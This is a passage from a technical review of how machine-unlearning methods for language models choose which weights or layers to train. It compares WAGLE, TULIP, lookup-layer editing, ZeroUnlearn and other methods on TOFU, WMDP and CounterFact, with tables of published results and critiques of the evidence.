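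$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

The first term measures how sensitive the forget loss is to shrinking the weight, and the second adjusts for refitting. WAGLE then trains the weights with the largest $|S_i|$.

The value of $\gamma$ largely determines what the mask selects. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the second term by a million. For a weight of 0.02, that term exceeds the first once the retain gradient is above $2 \times 10^{-8}$. A retain gradient with a total length of only 0.01, spread evenly over 6.7 billion weights, would already be about $10^{-7}$ per weight. The ranking is then close to a ranking by the product $g_f g_r$. In the six-weight example, this product is largest for A, C and E, the three weights with the largest retain gradients, so a score meant to protect retained knowledge can favour the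 weights that this knowledge depends on.

For two other tasks, unlearning the Harry Potter books and reducing toxicity, they set $\gamma$ to $10^4$ and $10^6$. The second term then becomes negligible, so the score depends almost entirely on the forget data.

Another problem with WAGLE's derivation is that refitting can exactly undo a rescaling, since doubling a multiplier and halving the weight leaves their product unchanged. If refitting returns the model to the same minimum, the exact answer to the bilevel problem is zero for any nonzero multiplier. The scores differ from zero only because of the approximation, so WAGLE's experiments are better evidence of its value than its derivation is.

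### Selecting neurons in SIMU

SIMU scores MLP outputs instead of individual weights. The score adds up the gradients of the forget loss $L_i$ as an output rises from zero to its normal value $\beta_i$ on example $i$ in $n$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Att} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_i \beta_i \left.\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a}\right|_{a = j\beta_i/n}$$

The sum approximates the total change in loss as the output grows from zero to its normal value. A single gradient measured at the normal value could miss an effect that has already levelled off there. However, a positive score under this formula means that the output makes the correct answer less likely, so unless their code reverses the sign, the mask selects outputs that lower the probability of the forget answers.

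The mask includes every output whose score exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest score in its own layer. Every layer therefore normally contributes at least one output, even if none of its outputs matters much, so the mask can't show that a fact depends on only a few layers. In LLaMA2-7B on TOFU, the mask selects 722 outputs, an average of about 23 per layer.

### Where the masks fall

Jia and colleagues examined WAGLE's mask for LLaMA2-7B-chat on TOFU. It kept 80% of all weights, but the share varied by module:

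| Module | Selection by WAGLE |
|---|---|
| Attention value and output matrices | Favoured |
| MLP matrices | Favoured |
| Attention query and key matrices | Selected less often |

The mask also selected more weights in early and middle layers than in late ones.

A mask of this size trains about 5.4 billion weights and excludes 1.3 billion. The query and key matrices hold about 1.1 billion weights, or 16% of the model, so freezing them entirely would account for most of the excluded weights. Because WAGLE's mask excludes only a minority of weights, it does not pinpoint where facts are stored. Jia and colleagues found that smaller masks worked less well and that training between 80% and 95% of the weights was usually best. The mask gives query and key matrices lower priority, which agrees with Sondej and colleagues' advice to freeze them, though that advice was about avoiding damage.

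Anjarlekar and Pombra's ratio also selected more MLP weights when a Llama2-7B model unlearned TOFU authors. They interpret this as a sign that MLPs are more involved in storing memorized content. But the ratio would also be high if the MLP weights mattered less to the retain set.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) presents FOM-UL, which selects whole layers. It ranks them by the length of the forget gradient divided by the length of the retain gradient. It starts with the highest-ranked layers and adds the next one if the model still remembers too much. Ranjan and colleagues varied the selection in Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. Both scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 10.

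| Layers selected | Forget answers remembered | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Four middle-to-late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight layers, mostly middle to late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Twelve layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |

In the paper's example, the four middle-to-late layers are at about 60%, 70% and 85% of the network's depth and at the end. They did far better than the four early layers, but without a comparison to randomly selected layers, we can't tell how much the score contributed.

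Ranjan and colleagues also list identical scores for the original Llama model on TOFU and three other datasets, including news articles and Harry Potter text, which is hard to explain and a reason to be cautious about their numbers. For Llama2-7B they report 7 million trainable weights, less than half of one attention matrix, so most of the weights in the selected layers must have stayed frozen.

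FOM-UL favours later layers, which seems to conflict with WAGLE's selection of early and middle ones. The models differ, but the way each method scores weights may explain part of the disagreement. On TOFU, WAGLE approximately multiplies the forget and retain gradients, which favours layers where both are large. Wang and colleagues found that forget gradients in Llama-2-7B were largest in the early layers. FOM-UL divides one gradient by the other, so a layer doesn't score higher just because both are large.

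### Gains over full and random masks

If a mask helps only because it freezes some weights, a random mask of the same size should do equally well. Jia and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-7B-chat, with 10% of TOFU's authors as the forgetting target. Each cell gives their average scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge, and higher is better for both. Preference optimization here means training the model to refuse.

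| Unlearning method | All weights | Random mask | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| NPO | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
| Preference optimization | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE did better than both alternatives in every comparison, but only its gain in retention with NPO is large. With gradient difference, its higher forgetting score comes entirely from one of the score's four parts, a statistical test of whether the model treats forget and retain questions differently. The model's answers to forget questions overlapped slightly more with the true answers under WAGLE than when every weight was trainable (0.575 against 0.554).

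On WMDP, WAGLE raised Zephyr-7B's post-unlearning MMLU accuracy from 44.6% to 55.3% with gradient difference and from 37.5% to 50.3% with NPO, and it slightly improved forgetting. Jia and colleagues did not test a random mask there, so it is unclear how much WAGLE's scores contributed. RMU forgot about as much in the same model and kept MMLU accuracy at 57.1% with far fewer trainable weights, so a good mask evidently can't make up for every weakness of an unlearning loss.

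Anjarlekar and Pombra compared several masks. On TOFU, they used refusal training and measured how often answers contained the key facts. On WMDP, they used NPO. All values are percentages.

| Weights trained | TOFU forget set | TOFU retain set | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.8 | 95.6 | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| All | 2.7 | 87.0 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Random mask | 2.7 | 86.6 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
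| Largest forget gradients | 3.4 | 88.5 | 27.4 | 56.5 |
| WAGLE | 3.6 | 91.3 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Gradient ratio | 1.6 | 93.3 | 28.0 | 57.0 |
| Gradient ratio with noise | 1.5 | 93.3 | 26.0 | 57.7 |

On TOFU, the ratio mask kept about six points more of the retained facts than training all the weights did. The random mask gave no benefit, so the choice of weights mattered. The gain did not extend to general world facts, which are not in the retain set. Accuracy on those was 85.6% with either mask, compared with 88.1% when all the weights were trained.

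On WMDP, the ratio mask without noise was no better than training all the weights. The random mask led to less forgetting but slightly better retention, as weaker unlearning would. Adding noise to all the weights gave 27.5% and 57.4%, so some of the advantage in the last row comes from the noise. Each cybersecurity score has a sampling error of about one point, and most of the other differences are no larger than that.

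The results for SIMU and FOM-UL include no comparison with a random mask. On LUME, a benchmark of creative texts, invented personal details and real documents, SIMU's LLaMA2-7B model answered 71.5% of retained knowledge questions correctly, against 62.1% with every weight trainable. Neither model answered any of the forget questions correctly. In OLMo-1B on TOFU, where SIMU selected most of the MLP outputs, the two scores were nearly the same, at 85.4% and 85.0%. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss, FOM-UL's selection reduced the memory score from 4.24 to 2.96 and raised the retained knowledge score from 2.07 to 2.42.

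### Better retention without finding the fact

The six-weight example shows how a mask can improve retention without locating where the fact is stored. Suppose weight A stores the fact but also supports many other answers. The ratio mask freezes A, and unlearning trains B, D and F to cancel its effect on the forget questions. The model stops giving the answer and keeps its other abilities, so the mask does well on both forgetting and retention. But the fact is still in A, and undoing the changes to B, D and F would bring the answer back.

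A mask can outperform random masks because it spares the weights that other tasks need, even if its choice has nothing to do with where the fact is stored. A better control would select weights with small retain gradients and ignore the forget set. If that mask did just as well, the forget gradients would have contributed nothing.

Another useful test would train only the weights that a mask excludes. This should cause little forgetting if the fact can be changed only in the weights the mask selects. That result is unlikely, because RMU works with quite different sets of layers. Models with facts planted in known weights allow a more direct check of whether a score selects the right weights.

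### Locations that go out of date

WAGLE and FOM-UL compute their scores once, before unlearning begins. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether locations found this way stay valid during training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on several tasks and repeatedly extracted the circuit for each task, meaning the connected components that account for most of the model's performance on it. They measured each connection's effect on the output by patching it, then added up the changes in these effects over training.

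The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the model already did well, and their attention components changed more than their MLP components. A mask chosen before training may therefore freeze a component that would have become important later. On an arithmetic task, training only 800 components from the original circuit worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP.

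They ran the same comparison for two unlearning tasks, WMDP biology and induction (the skill of continuing a repeated pattern). They measured forgetting as the percentage of wrong answers on the target task, and retention as accuracy on a set of science questions.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting (%) | Retention (%) | Attention shift | MLP shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
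| WMDP biology | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| WMDP biology | Original circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Original circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that localization looks effective for factual knowledge because the MLP circuits behind it change slowly, so an old location stays roughly right. The results give this some support. The original circuit beat the random selection by about two points on both measures for biology, but by less than one point for induction. Even the biology gap is small relative to the sampling error, which is over one point in each forgetting score. Freezing components also made the remaining circuit shift more in both tasks.

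To test whether better timing would help, they trained the arithmetic model without restrictions, extracted its final circuit, and used that circuit as the mask for a new run from the original weights. This mask worked clearly better than the original circuit, which supports their claim that the original circuit was out of date. The method isn't practical, though, because choosing the mask requires a complete training run.

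Gradient-based scores also change during unlearning. *AIM* (2026) compares the Fisher information of the weights in a multimodal model's vision encoder before and after unlearning. The cosine similarity was 0.67–0.79 for the retain data and 0.61–0.66 for the forget data. Because Fisher values are never negative, even unrelated sets of scores would have a similarity above zero, so these figures may understate the change.

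Recomputing the scores during training would keep a mask up to date but would not make it better evidence of where the fact was stored, because once the model has begun to forget, the forget gradients partly reflect changes unlearning has already made.

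## Choosing layers by where facts are looked up

Gradient scores rank weights by their effect on a loss, regardless of what those weights do during recall. Some researchers instead study how a model recalls a fact and then train only the layers that seem responsible. If early MLPs look up a subject's attributes and later attention extracts the one needed to answer the prompt, changing the lookup should work better than changing the extraction. Later layers can't extract a fact that the lookup never supplies, but if only the extraction is damaged, the model might still reach the fact by another route when a user asks in a different way.

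Guo and colleagues built a method on this reasoning. Other researchers also studied the model to choose layers, but their choices ranged from layer 3 of 26 to layers well past the middle of the network.

### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and with two sets of facts. Sports Facts links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. CounterFact covers many kinds of facts, of which they kept those where the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%. In most tasks, the model had to learn a false answer in place of the true one:

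- 16 or 64 athletes received one of the other two sports.
- All the athletes in one sport received golf.
- 16 or 64 CounterFact facts received a false answer, either all at once or, for the 64, in four successive groups.

In a separate unlearning task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player without learning a replacement. With $p$ for the probability of the correct sport and $z$ for its score, the loss and its gradient are

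$$L = -\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p$$

The push on the score therefore fades as the model forgets, whereas under gradient ascent it grows.

To find the lookup layers for Sports Facts, Guo and colleagues trained a probe after each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the hidden states. Probe accuracy rose sharply across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the hidden states represented the sport, but the researchers left them out because the heads might have other functions.

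CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so the search there took two steps, both using path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves all other paths unchanged. The first step was to look for attention heads and MLPs that directly affected the final score of the right answer, which were called the extraction mechanism. The second was to look for MLPs that affected the score through that mechanism. Those with the largest effects were treated as the lookup layers.

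They compared this choice with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients. If $a$ is a component's activation and $s$ the score of the answer, attribution patching estimates the effect of restoring the component as

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

Guo and colleagues call both methods output tracing because they rate a component only by its effect on the final answer. They set the thresholds so that each selection contained the same number of weights. For further comparison, they trained random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

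### New question formats and relearning

Guo and colleagues trained with a single prompt format, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Afterwards, they also asked multiple-choice questions with four sports as options. The table gives the results for unlearning basketball players, as percentages of correct answers.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
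|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

When the components selected by attribution patching were trained, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still chose it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Forgetting carried over to multiple choice much better after training the lookup MLPs, but it also carried over well after training all the weights. These two scores, 11% and 20%, are both below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that had never learned the sports would not avoid the right answer, so the lower score doesn't necessarily show better forgetting.

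The lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the edit gave selected athletes a new sport. In the multiple-choice format, models with trained lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any of the others. When the edit changed a whole sport to golf, most layer selections did about equally well. One general change may be enough to relabel a sport, whereas a change for 16 athletes has to depend on their names. On CounterFact, the lookup layers again did best in multiple choice.

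Guo and colleagues also tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half, whose sports the retraining data didn't reveal. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited in the lookup layers. But editing all weights, all MLPs or random selections gave results close to those for the lookup layers, so the experiment is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% accuracy.

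Probes gave similar results. In models edited through output tracing, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. This is partly because an edit that changes only later layers leaves the early states unchanged, so probes give the same results there as before.

### How far output tracing favours extraction

Guo and colleagues attribute the failures of output tracing to its tendency to select extraction components. To check this on CounterFact, they trained a mask that set about 6 million weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Each selection limited which weights the mask could remove. The table gives the percentage of each mechanism's weights that the mask removed.

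| Weights available to the mask | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Causal tracing | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All MLPs | 0 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| All weights | 1.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Lookup MLPs | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The shares are higher for extraction than for lookup under attribution patching and when all weights were available, mainly because of the attention heads. The difference is very small for causal tracing. The causal tracing mask removed 6 million weights, including 1.52 million extraction weights and 1.42 million lookup weights. About half belonged to neither mechanism.

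The shares also don't account for how many of each mechanism's weights the mask could remove. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the extraction MLP weights but 9% of the lookup weights. When the mask started from this selection, training removed a larger share of the lookup weights available to it (1.35%) than of the extraction MLP weights (0.24%).

The selections are better evidence for the explanation. Attribution patching scored later MLPs highest in all three models. Causal tracing on CounterFact also favoured extraction layers in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-2-9B it selected some of the lookup layers.

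### Whether localization helps to choose a layer

The poor results of causal tracing fit an earlier objection. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of editing individual facts there. The tracing effect barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. Suppose tracing peaks at layer 5 for one fact and at layer 15 for another, but both edits work best at layer 6. A designer could then edit layer 6 every time without tracing each fact.

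Tracing tests which states are sufficient to restore an answer, while an edit only has to override the answer, which it can do at a layer that had little part in recall. The edited model may also compute its new answer elsewhere. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compares successful and failed edits and reports that attention in the middle and late layers does most to promote the new answer.

Guo and colleagues accept the objection for causal tracing, but reply that it doesn't apply to every kind of localization, because a method that identifies the lookup stage can find better places to edit than one that measures only effects on the output.

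Their results support part of this reply. In the original prompt format, nearly all selections did about equally well on the editing tasks. The differences appeared in other formats, which Guo and colleagues did not use to choose the learning rates. Training the lookup layers also worked better than training random MLPs with the same number of weights, so the gain didn't come just from training fewer weights or from leaving out attention.

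It is less clear that choosing layers by lookup caused the gain. On Sports Facts, the chosen MLPs formed one block near the start of the network, while the random MLPs could come from any depth. An early change passes through more of the network and may carry over to new formats for that reason alone. Training a block of the same size at layers 10 to 16, for example, would help separate the two explanations. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on which components were trained, but they tuned it for only three selections and reused those values for the others. Training the random components, which left 95% of the basketball facts in place, may have needed a higher rate.

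The reply also doesn't address predictions for individual facts. Guo and colleagues chose one set of lookup layers for a whole group of facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps decide where to edit it. A designer could accept both results and train early MLPs by default, without tracing individual facts.

### Grafting a state into the retain model

Kim and colleagues choose a layer for each input. Their method, TULIP, is based on an experiment that separates forming an answer from reading it out.

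Kim and colleagues used a full model and a retain model based on Llama-3.1-8B, with TOFU's 5% forget set. They gave each model a forget question and the true answer up to some token, and had it predict the next token. The retain model was right 61% of the time, presumably because many tokens in an answer are easy to guess from the words before them. They then replaced the retain model's hidden state at the final position, at one layer, with the full model's state from the same layer. After the retain model's remaining layers ran on the replaced state, its accuracy rose to 100%.

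The retain model had never seen these facts, so the missing information must have come from the grafted state. Causal tracing can't establish this, because the model that receives the restored state already knows the fact and its later layers may supply the answer. The experiment also shows that a model can read out the answer without having been trained on the forget set.

The perfect score by itself is not surprising. If the graft comes after the last layer, only the retain model's final normalization and unembedding still run, and these probably differ little from the full model's. The more useful result is how early the graft begins to work. For an answer token $t$ in context $x$, Kim and colleagues define the boundary as

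$$\ell^*(x) = \min\{\ell : \text{grafts at layers } \ell, \ell+1, \dots, L \text{ all produce } t\}$$

They call the computation up to this layer "formation" and the rest "readout". The boundary between the two varied widely among the tokens that the retain model could not predict by itself. They conclude that no single layer suits a whole forget set.

The formation stage includes more than fact lookup. The graft replaces only the state at the final position, which receives the attribute after attention has extracted it from the subject's tokens. A boundary at layer 20 is therefore consistent with lookup in layers 2 to 8. The boundary marks where the answer has become usable at the final position, which may be many layers after the weights that store it.

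### How TULIP chooses a layer and removes the answer

Finding the exact boundary requires a retain model, which a designer normally doesn't have. TULIP instead uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary as the earliest layer from which the target token stays the top token. If the target is "Paris" and the top tokens over a model's last six layers are "a", "Paris", "the", "Paris", "Paris" and "Paris", the estimate is the fourth of these layers. It isn't the second, because the top token changes to "the" in the third.

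Let $\phi(h)$ be the normalized hidden state at the estimated layer, and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding that belongs to the target token. The forget loss is their squared cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\phi(h) \cdot u_t}{\lVert \phi(h) \rVert\,\lVert u_t \rVert}\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is smallest when the two vectors are perpendicular, which gives the token a logit-lens score of zero. Any token with a positive score then ranks above it. Unlike gradient ascent, which keeps rewarding lower probabilities for the true answer, this loss does not reward pushing the score below zero.

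The main measure on TOFU is forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with the retain model. For each question, the truth ratio is the typical probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a reworded right answer. A statistical test compares the two models' distributions of this ratio, and forget quality is the test's p-value. A value near 1 means the test found hardly any difference, and a value near 0 means the models clearly differ. The same difference yields a lower value on a larger forget set because the test covers more questions. The table gives averages over three runs of Llama-3.1-8B. Utility is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on knowledge it should retain.

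| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

TULIP's advantage is largest on the 10% set, where the test could easily distinguish most of the other methods' models from the retain model. With Llama-3.2-3B on the same set, however, LUNAR scored higher than TULIP (0.37 versus 0.16), although LUNAR's utility was lower.

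The comparison on WMDP is less fair to RMU. TULIP reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 37.0% in biology and 26.7% in cybersecurity, while RMU reduced it only to 45.2% and 34.9%. But Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's target layer between layers 20 and 25, where Dang and colleagues had found that RMU with a fixed scale fails. RMU's developers used layer 7 and got 31.2% and 28.2%. Part of the gap between the two RMU results may also come from the retain texts, which in Kim and colleagues' test covered the same subjects as the forget texts and so made the task harder for every method.

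### Whether the match between input and layer matters

To test the choice of layer separately from the loss, Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for all inputs. Forget quality was highest near the second-to-last layer, but it was still lower than when each input had its own layer. Moving every input's layer up or down from its estimate also made forgetting worse. Both tests used a single run per setting, and forget quality can vary a lot between runs.

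Other losses also improved when Kim and colleagues applied them at TULIP's layers. Utility rose from 0.80 to 0.94 for gradient difference, and forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 for RMU. Some of the improvement may come from spreading the loss over several depths or from leaving out the last layers. One could test whether matching layers to inputs matters by giving each input the layer estimated for a different, randomly chosen input.

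The loss also removes the answer from only one direction at one layer. TULIP's forget quality on the 5% set held up well when the questions were reworded (0.81) but fell from 0.89 to 0.30 when Kim and colleagues stored the weights with 4 bits. They suspect that such a localized change doesn't survive coarse rounding. The logit lens can miss an answer that lies in other directions, so training against the lens could leave such an answer in place. Grafting the unlearned model's states into the full model would show whether the full model's later layers can still extract the answer.

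### ZeroUnlearn and the cost of editing early

Lin and colleagues used causal tracing on 1,000 prompts to choose layers for ZeroUnlearn, their editing method. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs often had the strongest effect in the early layers, as the usual account of recall predicts. But editing those layers badly damaged the models' general abilities. For two Llama models, they therefore edited the middle layers instead, where restoring MLP outputs had its greatest effect at the last token of the prompt.

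With 50 CounterFact facts in Llama-3.2-3B, ZeroUnlearn's edits to three down projections lowered the average probability of the original answers to 0.4%, while NPO training on the same projections left it at 17.0%. Editing worked better in a different place from where tracing had located recall, which supports Hase and colleagues more than Guo and colleagues.

The damage from early edits may be partly specific to ZeroUnlearn. The method multiplies the MLP's output matrix $W$ by a new matrix $D$:

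$$\tilde W = DW, \qquad M_f^{\top} D = 0$$

The columns of $M_f$ are the MLP's original outputs for the forget facts. The condition prevents the edited MLP from producing any output along those directions, whatever the input. With 50 facts, the MLP loses at most 50 of its 3,072 output dimensions in Llama-3.2-3B, but with 1,000 facts it could lose almost a third. As the number of facts rose from 10 to 1,000, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.2%. Later layers build on the output of early ones, so losing these directions in an early layer could be especially harmful. AlphaEdit edits fairly early layers of Llama3-8B, but it doesn't impose this condition.

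### Middle layers for forgetting across languages

A model that has unlearned a fact in English may still produce it in German. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) looked for layers where unlearning in a few languages would carry over to the rest. Their method, MUTE, uses centered kernel alignment to measure how similarly each layer's hidden states represent the same content in different languages, and a second score to measure how strongly those states cluster by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 to 23 had high similarity and weak clustering. The threshold for clustering depends on a constant that the researchers set separately for each model.

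They fine-tuned this model on school subjects in seven languages. They then trained it to unlearn chemistry using English, Spanish and Portuguese data, with history and law as the retain set. The table shows average accuracy over all seven languages when RMU trained only one layer.

| Layer trained | Chemistry (%) | History and law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 44.6 |
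| 9 | 1.3 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 59.1 |

Training layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but ruined the model's performance in languages that were not in the training data. In German, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. MUTE selects layer 9 for RMU because it is the first layer where similarity between languages peaks, but layer 16 gave better results on both measures.

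How much damage training an early layer does depends heavily on the loss. With SimNPO, training a single very early layer left chemistry at 0.7% and history and law at 55.3%, close to the 0.0% and 58.6% from training layer 9. A small step along SimNPO's gradient evidently does less harm in an early layer than RMU's push towards a random vector.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 30 to hidden states that have already become specific to each language, but differences between languages can't be the main reason, because chemistry accuracy also stayed at 86% in English, one of the training languages. RMU often fails in late layers even when unlearning in only one language. The layers MUTE selected varied by model, from layer 5 in BLOOM-7b1 to layer 19 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

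### Layer 3 in a study with sparse autoencoders

The earliest choice comes from SSPU, a method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied to Gemma-2-2b-it in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of vectors, called features, and rebuilds a hidden state from a few of them. Ideally each feature stands for something recognizable, such as cyber threats.

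To choose a layer, they tested six of the model's 26 layers. At each one, they selected features that were active on cybersecurity text and then steered the model along them as it answered WMDP questions:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the vector of feature $j$ and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Accuracy dropped most at layer 3, the earliest layer tested, and less at deeper layers.

This procedure favours early layers whether or not they store the facts, because a disturbance of a given size usually has more effect near the start of the network, as with RMU. The choice also did not account for damage to other abilities. Steering with one cybersecurity feature at a strength of −200 reduced accuracy on MMLU from 56.8% to 35.8%, and on mathematical word problems to zero.

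SSPU uses steering only to choose the layer. It selects features by how active they are on forget and retain text, then trains the up projections in layers 1 to 3 to push the hidden states for forget text towards directions unrelated to the topic. SSPU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 37.6% to 23.9%, compared with 27.1% for RMU. MMLU accuracy stayed near 56% with both. RMU trained the same matrices in this comparison, so SSPU's advantage is evidence for its training loss, not for the choice of layer 3.

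### Why the answers differ

| Method | Model and number of layers | Basis for the choice | Layer chosen | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic unlearning, on Sports Facts | Llama-3-8B, 32 | Probes begin to identify the sport | 2–8 | MLPs in those layers |
| TULIP | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | The answer stays the top token | Varies by input | All layers up to the chosen one, and later ones through the retain term |
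| ZeroUnlearn | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 | Tracing effect at the last token | Middle, including 16 | Down projections in three layers |
| MUTE with RMU | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | Hidden states are similar across languages | 9 | That layer only |
| SSPU | Gemma-2-2b-it, 26 | Steering lowers accuracy most | 3 | Up projections in layers 1–3 |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because methods examine different token positions and use the chosen layer differently. Facts about an athlete can appear at the last token of the name in layer 5 and reach the end of the prompt in layer 20, so a method that examines the subject will choose an earlier layer than one that examines the final position. When TULIP places its loss at layer 20, the gradient reaches every layer below, including those where the lookup happens, whereas MUTE would change nothing below layer 20 if it chose that layer.

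Other differences come from the methods' goals. A change that works in seven languages has to affect something the languages share, and a change that survives a new question format can't depend on one way of extracting the answer. SSPU's steering test is meant to find the layer where a disturbance does the most harm. These requirements can lead researchers to choose different layers even if the model stores each fact in a single place.

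Which layers work also depends on the form of the update. SimNPO could use a very early layer that RMU could not use without damaging performance in other languages, and ZeroUnlearn had to avoid early layers like those AlphaEdit routinely edits. Whether a method works at a layer is therefore weak evidence about whether facts are stored there.

A fairer comparison would keep the loss and the number of trained MLPs fixed and move the trained block from the first layers to the last, tuning the learning rate at each position. Repeating this in models where probes first identify the fact at different depths would show whether a block works well because it does the lookup or because it is early. There would be good evidence for training the lookup layers if the best block moved later in models with later lookup. If it stayed near the start in every model, designers could train early layers without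 searching for where lookup happens.

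## Tests in which the storage location is known

An unlearning method can succeed by changing weights that don't store the fact, so some researchers write new facts into weights they choose. They can then compare those weights with the ones that a localization method selects or an unlearning method changes.

### Why another localization method can't be the reference

Boglioni and colleagues object to an easier test that uses an ordinary model. The test would run an attribution method, which scores how much each weight or neuron contributes to an answer, and treat the top scorers as the place where the fact is stored. They argue that this is circular because it measures only how well two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

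If the reference is the set of weights with the largest forget gradients, gradient ascent with a plain optimizer would score well whether or not those weights store the fact, because it moves them most. A method that changed the true storage weights would score badly if their gradients were small.

Researchers can control where a fact is stored by planting it in the model. They choose a set of weights before the model has seen the fact, then freeze all the others while the model learns it, so anything the model learns must be stored in the chosen weights. However, some of the chosen weights may not help store the fact, and the model still needs the frozen weights to recognize the question and produce the answer.

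### Finding planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used planting to test five localization methods. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, so the models' older training data could not contain them. For each sentence, they took a new copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors at random from all layers, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Each localization method then selected neurons, and its score was the percentage of the neurons with trained value vectors that it found.

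The simplest method ranks neurons by the size of their coefficient times the length of their value vector. Another silences each neuron in turn and measures the loss. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero. The last two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks and learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while still letting the model recite the sentence.

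In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues used text that the models had memorized during pretraining, whose true location is unknown. They silenced the neurons that each method selected for one passage, then measured how many tokens the model got wrong in that passage and in other memorized passages. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. Each method selected the same share of neurons as the researchers had planted information in for the first two columns, and 0.5% of neurons for the last two.

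| Method | Planted neurons found, 1% planted | Planted neurons found, 0.1% planted | Accuracy lost on target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
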